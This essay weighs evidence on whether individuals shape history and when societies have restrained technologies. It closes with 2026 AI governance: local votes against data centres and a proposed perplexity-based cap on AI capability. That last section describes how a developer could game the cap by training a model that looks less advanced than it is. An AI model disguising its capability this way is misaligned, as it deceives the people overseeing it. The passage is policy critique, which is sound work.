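The effect came from autocrats, for whom the estimate was 2.1 points. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect among democratic leaders, but their sample included only 22, too few to rule out a modest effect. The overall evidence is also not conclusive. If leaders made no difference, one of the two main tests would still give a result this strong about 6% of the time, and the other about 2%.

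The method compares leaders with their successors, so a president who transformed the economy exactly as any colleague would have done counts as having no effect. That is the right answer to Engels's question, but not to the question of who did the work. The result also doesn't identify which leaders were good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero, because growth varies so much for other reasons that a leader's record is weak evidence of the leader's own contribution.

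### Failed assassinations and inbred kings

In November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off. Bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin, so he had to catch a train. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, used this kind of luck to study what happens when a leader is killed. They found 298 reported attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. They mainly compared successes with failures among the 251 attempts in which the assassin used the weapon.

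After an assassination attempt on an autocrat, countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy by the following year if he died than if he survived. The gap was 19 points after ten years but much smaller after twenty. Killing a democratic leader didn't change a country's institutions, and whether an attempt succeeded had no detectable effect on whether a new war began.

These figures compare killing an autocrat with trying and failing, so they don't measure the effect of making an attempt. About three-quarters of attempts fail, and Jones and Olken found signs that autocrats who survive tighten their grip slightly. On average, the effects of successful and failed attempts roughly cancel out. This part of the study is more speculative, because attempts don't happen at random and are more common in autocracies and in wartime. But if it is right, someone who tries to kill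 an autocrat can greatly change a country but can't predict in which direction.

Hereditary monarchy provides a different kind of chance, because the heir usually took the throne whether or not he was fit to rule. Europe's royal families also married their relatives for generations without knowing that this could damage their children's minds. The parents of Carlos II of Spain were uncle and niece, and they shared so many other ancestors that he was more inbred than the child of a brother and sister normally is. He began to talk at four and walk at eight.

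*History's Masters*, by Ottinger and Voigtländer, covers 339 reigns in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. It uses ratings of rulers' ability by Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century biologist who turned to history. Woods might have rated kings as clever because their countries did well, so the main test, on up to 238 reigns, uses only the part of ability that inbreeding predicted. A ruler one standard deviation more able gained about 16% more territory over a reign and 14% more urban population. Where parliaments limited the ruler's power, ability made almost no difference.

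The 16% figure depends on the assumption that inbreeding affected states only by making rulers less able. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, parents married within the family because their country was already in trouble. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the test with only inbreeding from more distant ancestors, and the result held. Their own ratings of the rulers also gave similar results to Woods's ratings.

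The study is good evidence that individual kings affected which states grew. It is weaker evidence that they changed Europe as a whole, since land that one ruler gained generally came from another. Large states might have replaced small ones at much the same pace whoever ruled Spain.

### What happens to a field when its star dies

Scientists can't order anyone to work on a problem, but an eminent one may shape what others study. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. It used an algorithm that compares the content of papers to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked, then compared these with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

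After a star's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by about 5%, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The newcomers mostly came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different earlier research. The increase was largest among the most cited papers, with the newcomers' output in the top 1% by citations rising by about 38%.

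Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a star scientist was enough to put outsiders off, and the stars don't seem to have kept them away mainly by controlling grants or journals. If so, a scientist can hold back rival ideas for decades without meaning to.

The scientists in the study died at 61 on average, and most had probably already made their main discoveries. The study therefore can't show what would have happened if they had never become scientists, and it adds little to the evidence on whether inventors are replaceable. It does suggest that the number of papers can be a poor measure of influence, because a field may publish as many papers after a star scientist's death while its ideas change. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to sciences organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where they are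 enormous.

### Eight versions of the same pop chart

Researchers can rerun history on a small scale. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did so with a website called Music Lab, which they described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

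The eight worlds produced different charts. "Lockdown", by a band called 52 Metro, ranked 26th among people who chose without seeing the counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Songs that ranked very high without the counts seldom did badly, and songs that ranked very low seldom did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere. When the researchers listed songs in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore, popular songs pulled further ahead and the results became less predictable.

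This is the most direct evidence that the same starting conditions can produce different outcomes, but it only applies to cheap things that people choose partly because others have chosen them. Early popularity wouldn't be enough to make a steam engine catch on if it tended to explode. Bad choices also put states at a disadvantage against their rivals, a penalty that people don't face when they pick a bad free download.

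The success of "Lockdown" wasn't fixed in advance, but nobody decided it either. So showing that history could have gone differently doesn't show that anyone controlled it.

### Petrov and Arkhipov

People who reject the claim that technology's future is already fixed often point to moments when the course of events seems to have depended on one person. The usual examples are two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasily Arkhipov, who are each said to have prevented a nuclear war. People who make this argument say that a few people at a few decisive moments matter more than millions of others, and that if enough such moments follow one another, small differences multiply and possible histories move further apart.

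Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when satellite warnings indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warnings. Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them that it was a false alarm, although he later put the odds at about even. He could not launch anything himself because the decision belonged to the Soviet leadership, and ground radars would soon have shown that no missiles were coming. Some versions of the story wrongly claim that he disobeyed orders by staying silent and that a report from him would have triggered retaliation.

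Experts disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nobody could have ordered a launch on evidence from a single system. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought Soviet leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated. Petrov believed his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have passed on the warning.

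Arkhipov's case is less certain. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small signalling charges around the submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Savitsky then calmed down, talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov did not describe a vote in which Arkhipov alone said no, though many retellings do. Arkhipov himself said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired warning shots. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that anyone came close to using the torpedo.

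Neither man is known to have saved the world by himself, but each may still have mattered enormously. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a different officer in Petrov's place would have reported an attack half the time, and that the leadership would have retaliated after one such report in twenty. Petrov's presence would then have lowered the chance of nuclear war that night by 2.5 percentage points. With hundreds of millions of lives at risk, achieving even a much smaller reduction would be among the most important things anyone did that century.

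Both cases support the claim that some people influence events far more than others. They are weaker evidence that histories keep diverging, because small differences can also cancel out, and because avoiding a catastrophe kept the world on the path it was already on. Nor do they show that people who change the course of events choose where it leads. Petrov got the result he wanted, but by his own estimate he was close to guessing.

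### Who ended the slave trade

Abolition is a better test of deliberate influence, because the campaigners said beforehand what they wanted. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to abolish the British slave trade. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that economic change mattered more to abolition than the campaigners' morals. He thought the British Caribbean's sugar colonies declined after the American Revolution and Britain's new industrial economy no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977), with evidence that the slave trade and the sugar colonies were still valuable, and in some respects growing, when Parliament acted. Britain also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's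 yearly spending, which it would hardly have needed to do if it were merely getting rid of a failing business.

Drescher's evidence seriously weakens the claim that falling profits ended the slave trade, but it doesn't show that a few campaigners were indispensable. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown pointed out that many people in Britain had disliked slavery for decades and had done nothing about it, so a change in moral opinion can't explain the campaign by itself. In his view, losing the American colonies made people anxious about the empire's moral standing, and opposing the slave trade became a way to restore it. If Britain had kept those colonies, their slaveholders might have joined the Caribbean planters to form a much stronger lobby.

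The philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was not inevitable, and that slavery might have lasted far longer without the campaign. He emphasises a small number of early Quaker activists, such as Benjamin Lay, who spent decades shaming slave-owning Quakers in Pennsylvania. MacAskill credits individuals with more influence than Brown's explanation requires. If the campaign depended on Britain's defeat in America, Lay's successors needed a war they hadn't started and could not have planned.

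Some economic explanations survive Drescher's criticism. Industrialisation might eventually have undermined slavery, by creating a large class of wage earners who saw slavery as a threat or by making Britain rich enough to afford to act on its principles. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both ran industrial economies with millions of forced labourers, so industry and free labour don't always go together.

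Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter, because they influenced one another. Quakers in Pennsylvania and London wrote to each other, and after 1807 Britain used its navy and treaties to press other countries to give up the slave trade. Enslaved people also forced change themselves, above all in the revolution that began in Haiti in 1791. The campaigners very probably affected when and how Britain acted. Whether most of the world would still have had legal slavery in 1950 without them is much more speculative, since historians can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

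### Close up and from far away

Dafoe notes that scholars who study events up close tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find determinism. The historian Thomas Misa made the same point earlier, in *How Machines Make History, and How Historians (and Others) Help Them to Do So* (1988). Part of the pattern may come from the methods, since a history of the last thousand years has to leave out individual committee meetings, while a history of one committee can't show what all committees have in common.

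But the pattern could also be real, because a steady advantage may eventually outweigh chance in national income, as it does in the spread of customs. Suppose that each leader rules for *L* = 10 years and shifts yearly growth up or down at random by *θ* = 1.5 percentage points, while a lasting advantage, such as good harbours, adds *s* = 1 point a year. After *t* years, the leaders have typically shifted the logarithm of national income by *θ*√(*Lt*), and the harbours have shifted it by *st*. The harbours' effect becomes larger than the leaders' after *θ*²*L*/*s*² years, or about 22. After ten years, the leader has typically changed income by about 16% and the harbours have raised it by 11%. After a century, the leaders' effect is typically about 61%, while the harbours have nearly tripled income.

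On these assumptions, a biographer and a historian of the whole century could both be right. Some of the findings fit this account. For instance, the effect of killing an autocrat weakens within twenty years, and when a scientist dies, outsiders' papers make up within about five years for the ones the scientist's collaborators don't write.

The reconciliation works only if the effects of individuals are independent and add up. The abilities of Spain's kings were not independent, because the royal family kept marrying relatives. Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that if Spain's rulers had been as little inbred as Prussia's, its European territory would have grown by 58% between 1500 and 1790 instead of shrinking by 7%. That is a large long-run effect of rulers' abilities, but it came from a marriage custom that lasted longer than any one king's reign.

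In Music Lab, early accidents grew instead of averaging out, so the eight charts would not have come to agree over a longer period. The same is true of a technology that becomes locked in. A nuclear war would have been a more extreme case, because sensible decisions by later officers could not have undone it. Scale can therefore explain why the two kinds of historian disagree about economic growth, where losses can often be recovered, but it doesn't show that impersonal forces always determine the long run.

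### Whether influential people got what they wanted

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, hoping that China would overtake Britain's steel output within about 15 years. It led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In a study of leaders and growth, a disaster like this counts as evidence that leaders matter, just as a successful reform does. A star scientist who unintentionally scares off newcomers also counts as having made a difference. These studies measure how much difference a person made, but they don't compare the result with what the person was trying to do.

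A second Music Lab experiment came closer to testing control. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity chart, so that visitors saw the most downloaded song listed as the least popular. Many songs became more popular because people believed they already were. But the best-liked songs gradually recovered, so even with complete control of the chart, the researchers could promote a mediocre song more easily than they could keep a good one unpopular. People also downloaded less music overall.

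Outside a laboratory, the British abolitionists may be the best example of a small group that chose a large social change and got it. But control means reaching a goal reliably, and one success can't show that. Their bill failed in 1791, and they had to wait 16 years for a Parliament that would pass it. To estimate how reliably such groups succeed, historians would need a list of campaigns and their original goals, including forgotten campaigns. They would also have to check whether the successes lasted, since American campaigners against alcohol won a constitutional ban in 1919, after decades of work, and lost it 14 years later.

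## When groups and governments have stopped or redirected a technology

American Prohibition was hard to enforce, partly because people could make alcohol at home and plenty of their neighbours wanted to buy it. Attempts to hold back a technology can run into the same trouble. They tend to last longer if cheating is hard to hide and people lose little by obeying, for example because they have a good substitute.

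The table compares eight attempts. They range from treaties that nearly every state has joined to the rules of Amish churches, which bind a few dozen families each.

| What people restrained | Who restrained it | For how long | Cost of abstaining | Substitutes | Could others see cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning people | Dozens of governments | Since the late 1990s | Small | Ordinary conception, IVF | Not easily |
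| Editing the genes of future children | At least 75 governments | Decades in some countries, with a known breach in 2018 | Small so far | Testing embryos for disease | Not easily |
| CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | Every member of the United Nations | Since 1987 | Modest | Yes, within a few years | Yes, by measuring the air |
| Nuclear power | Italy, Germany and others | Italy since 1990, Germany since 2023 | Large | Coal, gas, hydropower, later wind and solar | Yes |
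| Nuclear weapons | Most states | Since 1970 under treaty | Possibly a state's security | A nuclear-armed ally | Often, with inspections |
| Biological weapons | Nearly all states | Since 1975 under treaty, with Soviet cheating | Small for well-armed states | Other weapons | Rarely |
| Exports of strong encryption | The United States | Until 2000 | Lost sales, weaker security | Weak encryption | No |
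| Cars, mains electricity and other technologies | Amish church districts | About a century | Inconvenience | Horses, hired drivers, shared telephones | Yes, by neighbours |

### When abstaining costs little

In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and governments began to ban the cloning of people. The bans are patchy, since the United States never passed a national one and the United Nations' 2005 declaration on human cloning isn't binding. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, so anyone who tried to clone a person would risk many miscarriages and sick babies, and most couples have easier ways to have a child.

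In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly permitted it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) called heritable gene editing a notable case because countries barely pursue it, even though it could make them more competitive, and they did not explicitly coordinate to avoid it. Some European countries do, however, have a treaty against it.

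But a gene-edited child takes about two decades to grow up, and many couples at risk of passing on an inherited disease can already avoid it by testing embryos. Barnett and colleagues made a similar point about cloning. So we can learn little from either case about a technology that would bring benefits next year.

Giving up CFCs was a bigger sacrifice, because these chemicals were cheap, safe to handle and used in millions of refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and countries have since phased out almost 99% of the chemicals it covers.

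The United States had an unusually strong incentive to cut CFCs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reproduces an American government estimate that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion. The benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be worth $3,575 billion to it if other countries joined in and $1,373 billion if it acted alone. Unlike a society that disarms alone, the United States would therefore have gained from cutting CFCs even if every other country had kept using them. The estimate depends on the monetary value assigned to a life, but acting alone would have been worthwhile even if officials had overestimated the benefits fiftyfold.

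Poorer countries had less to gain from the treaty and wanted refrigerators, so it gave them later deadlines and, from 1990, money. It also restricted trade with countries that did not join. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, resisted regulation for years but began to support an international limit in 1986, when it could hope to sell the replacements.

Violations of the Montreal Protocol can be detected by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and by the next year others had traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The protocol is probably the best example of nearly all of humanity controlling a technology, because governments had a stated goal, a way of noticing when they were missing it and a way of correcting course.

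The Amish do something similar on a much smaller scale. Each church district has its own rules, which members review twice a year before taking communion. Many districts forbid members to own a car but let them hire a driver, or allow a telephone in a shared hut but not in the house. The sociologist Donald Kraybill explains in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* that the Amish do not object to machines as such and are mostly trying to keep families and neighbours close. Some districts let members try a device before deciding whether to allow it, which is roughly what Collingridge recommended.

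While restricting their use of technology, the Amish have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 now, or 3.5% a year, because they have large families and most of the children stay. In terms of the selection argument, their way of life has an advantage. However, they can manage without an army of their own because the country they live in has one.

### When a rival could gain by cheating

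States have found it much harder to give up weapons. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with the uranium mines, and carry out inspections. No country could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would dispose of its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first and work out the inspections afterward.

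Either order would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to give theirs up without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. A United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Better terms might not have produced an agreement, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme and may have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered.

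The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, was less ambitious. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while the others promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal before testing a weapon. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counted roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states had undertaken or considered, and noted that states had abandoned most of them.

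Many of these states had a nuclear-armed ally as a partial substitute. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, depended on American protection and stopped their programmes under American pressure. Abstaining may also have left some states less secure. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, though, so it is unclear whether keeping them would have protected it.

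Inspectors have a harder job with biological weapons, because much the same equipment can make vaccines or grow germs for weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed bad meat for more than a decade. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and lost little, since it had nuclear weapons and germs are slow and hard to aim.

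Software is even easier to hide. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while officials kept a copy of the key. By then people abroad had copies of PGP, a free encryption program that Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. MIT Press later published its source code as a book, which people overseas could legally buy and scan. Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers, but investigators dropped the best-known case, an investigation of Zimmermann, in 1996 without charging him. The government abandoned most of the controls in 2000.

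The export controls failed to contain encryption, but they left a lasting security weakness. In 2015, researchers found that many websites would still accept the deliberately weak encryption that companies had built for export in the 1990s, and that attackers could exploit it.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop a technology from spreading once the designs and skills exist and everyone can see the benefits. Encryption is a clear example. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, since most countries still don't have them even though the basic physics has been public since 1945. Building a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which usually takes a large plant to make, and satellites and inspectors have a chance of finding such a plant.

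### How solar power became cheap

Governments can also redirect people from one technology to another by making the second one cheaper. The cost of making something often falls by a constant fraction each time the total amount ever made doubles. If that fraction is *L*, and total output rises from *x*₀ to *x*, the cost becomes

*C*(*x*) = *C*(*x*₀) × (1 − *L*)ⁿ, where *n* = log₂(*x*/*x*₀).

For solar panels *L* has been about 20%. So ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in output, would cut the cost by 89%.

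The early doublings are hard to fund because the first buyers get expensive panels, while most of the benefit of the manufacturers' experience goes to later buyers, who pay nothing towards it. Spacecraft provided a small early market because they had few other sources of power. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. Chinese companies built enormous factories, at first largely to supply this subsidised European demand, and China later became the biggest market.

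According to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2023*, the average cost of electricity from large new solar plants fell from 46 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.4 cents in 2023. Onshore wind fell from 11.1 cents to 3.3. The world's solar capacity grew about 35-fold in the same period, a little over five doublings. At 20% per doubling, the formula gives a fall of 68%, but solar electricity became 90% cheaper. Cheaper loans and better ways of building solar farms probably account for some of the difference. The falling price also led people to buy more panels, so causation ran in both directions.

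Drago considers renewable energy one of the clearest examples of people steering technology, but he exaggerates in saying it provides close to half of all electricity. Renewables made up 46% of generating capacity at the end of 2024, according to the same agency. They produced about 32% of that year's electricity, according to the think tank Ember, because solar panels produce nothing at night and wind turbines often stand still. The world also burned a record amount of coal in 2024, so cheap renewables have not yet displaced the coal they were meant to replace.

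Germany greatly influenced the price of solar power but had less control over who would profit from it. Its politicians had hoped for a large domestic industry, but many German manufacturers went bankrupt when Chinese ones undercut them. Unlike a ban, however, the policy doesn't require anyone to check whether other countries are going along with it once solar power is cheaper than coal, because they then have a financial reason to use it.

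Nuclear plants at first became cheaper with each doubling of capacity, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition made each American plant more expensive and reduced the number that companies built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. By this account, safety oversight has raised American construction costs tenfold. This estimate may overstate the effect of regulation, because costs also rose in France, where the public was friendlier to nuclear power.

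AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that forgoing nuclear power lost some countries $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Italy reduced its losses by importing electricity from France, much of it nuclear. Countries can also reverse such decisions, as Belgium did in 2025 when it repealed its plan to phase out nuclear power.

### Whether an overwhelming advantage defeats every ban

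Barnett and colleagues propose that nobody can prevent a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, which would explain much of the table. In their view, countries could turn down nuclear power because coal and gas do nearly the same job, and nuclear weapons are the true test of the rule because nothing else is nearly as powerful.

Strong encryption was immediately useful and spread despite controls on it, whereas CFCs were easier to restrict because they had substitutes. Barnett and colleagues also cite Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated by carrying the designs abroad.

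Their example of the printing press is less convincing. They write that Catholic monarchies tried to limit the press and failed to curtail Protestantism. Protestantism did take over much of northern Europe, but Spain and Italy remained Catholic, probably in part because of censorship. Catholic rulers printed plenty of books themselves and wanted to stop only certain ones.

Nuclear weapons fit the rule if it means that somebody will build the weapon, since that had happened by 1945. If it means that every country with the means and a motive will build it, the rule is wrong about most of the programmes that Maas counted. The first version is more worrying when a single user could harm everyone. AI Impacts observes that two nuclear power plants are about twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restraint on AI as successful as that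 on nuclear power would not be enough.

The rule also leaves out whether rivals are in a position to use the technology. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. "Ban" is too strong, because the shoguns licensed gunsmiths and villagers kept guns to protect their crops. But Japan let its weapons fall far behind Europe's, even though guns had helped decide the wars that brought the Tokugawa to power. Guns still offered an overwhelming advantage, but the shoguns had defeated their rivals at home and foreign ones were far away, so for two centuries nobody was in a position to use that advantage against them. Japan began to rearm after American warships arrived in 1853.

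Even without a ban, people can be slow to take up something very valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace points out that about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930. She infers that economic forces are weaker than people think. Barnett and colleagues could reply that this was only an 11-year delay.

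Drago's complaint that the rule is unfalsifiable applies to the way Barnett and colleagues use it, but a more precise version could be tested. For example, the rule could be that if a technology would raise a country's output or military strength by at least 20% within ten years, compared with the best substitute, then at least one large country will be using it within 20 years of its becoming feasible, even if laws or treaties forbid it. The exact numbers matter less than choosing them before looking at the outcome. Officials could then apply the rule using estimates available at the time, as Kennedy's advisers could have done with the bomb.

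Stated this way, the rule doesn't cover geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. At the least favourable ends of both ranges, a country with 5% of the world economy that received 5% of the benefit would gain $50 billion a year for $10 billion, even if it paid for everything itself. No country has done it, and opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most of the experiments. The $50 billion is a large temptation to resist, but it is only about 1% of the output of an economy that size, far below 20%.

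Most other cases of restraint also fall below such a threshold, as do many failures of restraint, including encryption. Nuclear weapons clearly exceed it, and guns and industrial machinery probably do. The rule rests on too few cases to justify much confidence that every future ban will fail, but assuming that one will succeed would be just as rash.

Grace's more basic objection is that a kind of AI that would probably destroy its builders offers them no advantage, so they have no more reason to build it than any other useless machine. This is correct but incomplete, because they could still build it if they underestimated the danger or if the benefits came first.

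### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Grace lists many valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including fracking, genetically modified food and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing 500,000 people a year while American regulators prohibited human trials. Maas adds nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust", an early Soviet computer network and Edward Teller's idea for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has collected about 160 candidates in all and says many need much more analysis.

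AI Impacts offers some reasons why people resist such temptations. A drug company that deliberately infected volunteers to test a vaccine without permission might lose its standing in medicine and perhaps its business, which is worse than a fine. Regulators get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well, so they tend to be cautious. Scientists can make a subject taboo, although one person can break the taboo. For example, after a prominent article on geoengineering appeared in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

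However, counting successes can't show how often restraint works without a count of the technologies that might have been restrained. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others, and Maas also looks for restraint and delay. If 200 technologies were both tempting and dangerous, 160 successes would be a rate of 80%, but if there were 10,000, the rate would be 1.6%. Barnett and colleagues have the same problem with failures, since they offer a handful of them and explain away the exceptions.

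Maas argues that restraint has been more common than it looks, because people remember the weapons that armies used and forget the ones that were never built. Suppose people built 100 tempting technologies and abandoned another 100, and historians have records of 90 from the first group but only 30 from the second. They would conclude that people abandon a quarter of such technologies instead of half.

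On the other hand, someone looking for restraint may count too many cases of it, since many abandoned projects would not have worked or would have cost more than they were worth. Maas writes that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave a short range. Some of his other cases involve no restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, and English investors neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. These cases are good evidence against a fixed timetable for invention, but they don't show that people can choose to stop an invention.

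In a fairer test, a historian would pick the technologies first, as Potter did with inventions. The historian could list every weapon that the American armed forces seriously considered in 1960, record what officials then expected each to cost and achieve, and find out what happened to each one. Until someone does this, the cases can suggest which conditions help, but not how likely the next ban is to work.

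### Attempts to limit AI in 2026

Maas concluded in 2022 that AI lacked many of the features that had helped people give up other technologies. It had not gone through a long period of development without profitable uses, no single institution owned it, and the public had little aversion to it. The first two points are still true, but public aversion has grown, at least toward data centers.

On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

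These towns have a clear goal and the means to reach it, since nobody can hide a data centre. But their goal was mostly to protect the town, and a company that can't build in one place can build in another. The votes are therefore good evidence that groups can control where AI companies build, but so far only weak evidence that they can control AI. That evidence might become stronger if so many places refused data centres that computing power became scarce, much as opposition to nuclear plants eventually slowed the whole industry.

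Local votes can also change the conditions under which a technology develops. In 1974 leading biologists paused some experiments that combined genes from different species, and in 1975 they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites the biotechnology of that decade as a case where scientists tried to protect the public interest but could not settle the matter alone. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had considered them. The city then allowed them with extra safeguards, and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

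AI companies have begun to propose limits of their own. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, suggested that the leading developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity’s control over its own future". Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

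The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave a probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th word of a text with *N* words, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ].

A model that gave every word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers promise not to go below. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead.

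OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested loss as the measure a week earlier and published the company's own record. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to rely more on that stage, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways of training models.

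*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of a capability gain that a limit on loss would have missed. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after their first stage of training, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a company could cheat a limit on perplexity by training an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose the model gives ordinary words a probability of one in eight but words containing a Z only one in a billion. If one word in 100 contains a Z, the model's perplexity rises from 8 to about 9.6, so it looks less advanced although it may be just as capable. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be better than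 nothing and could be one part of a good system.

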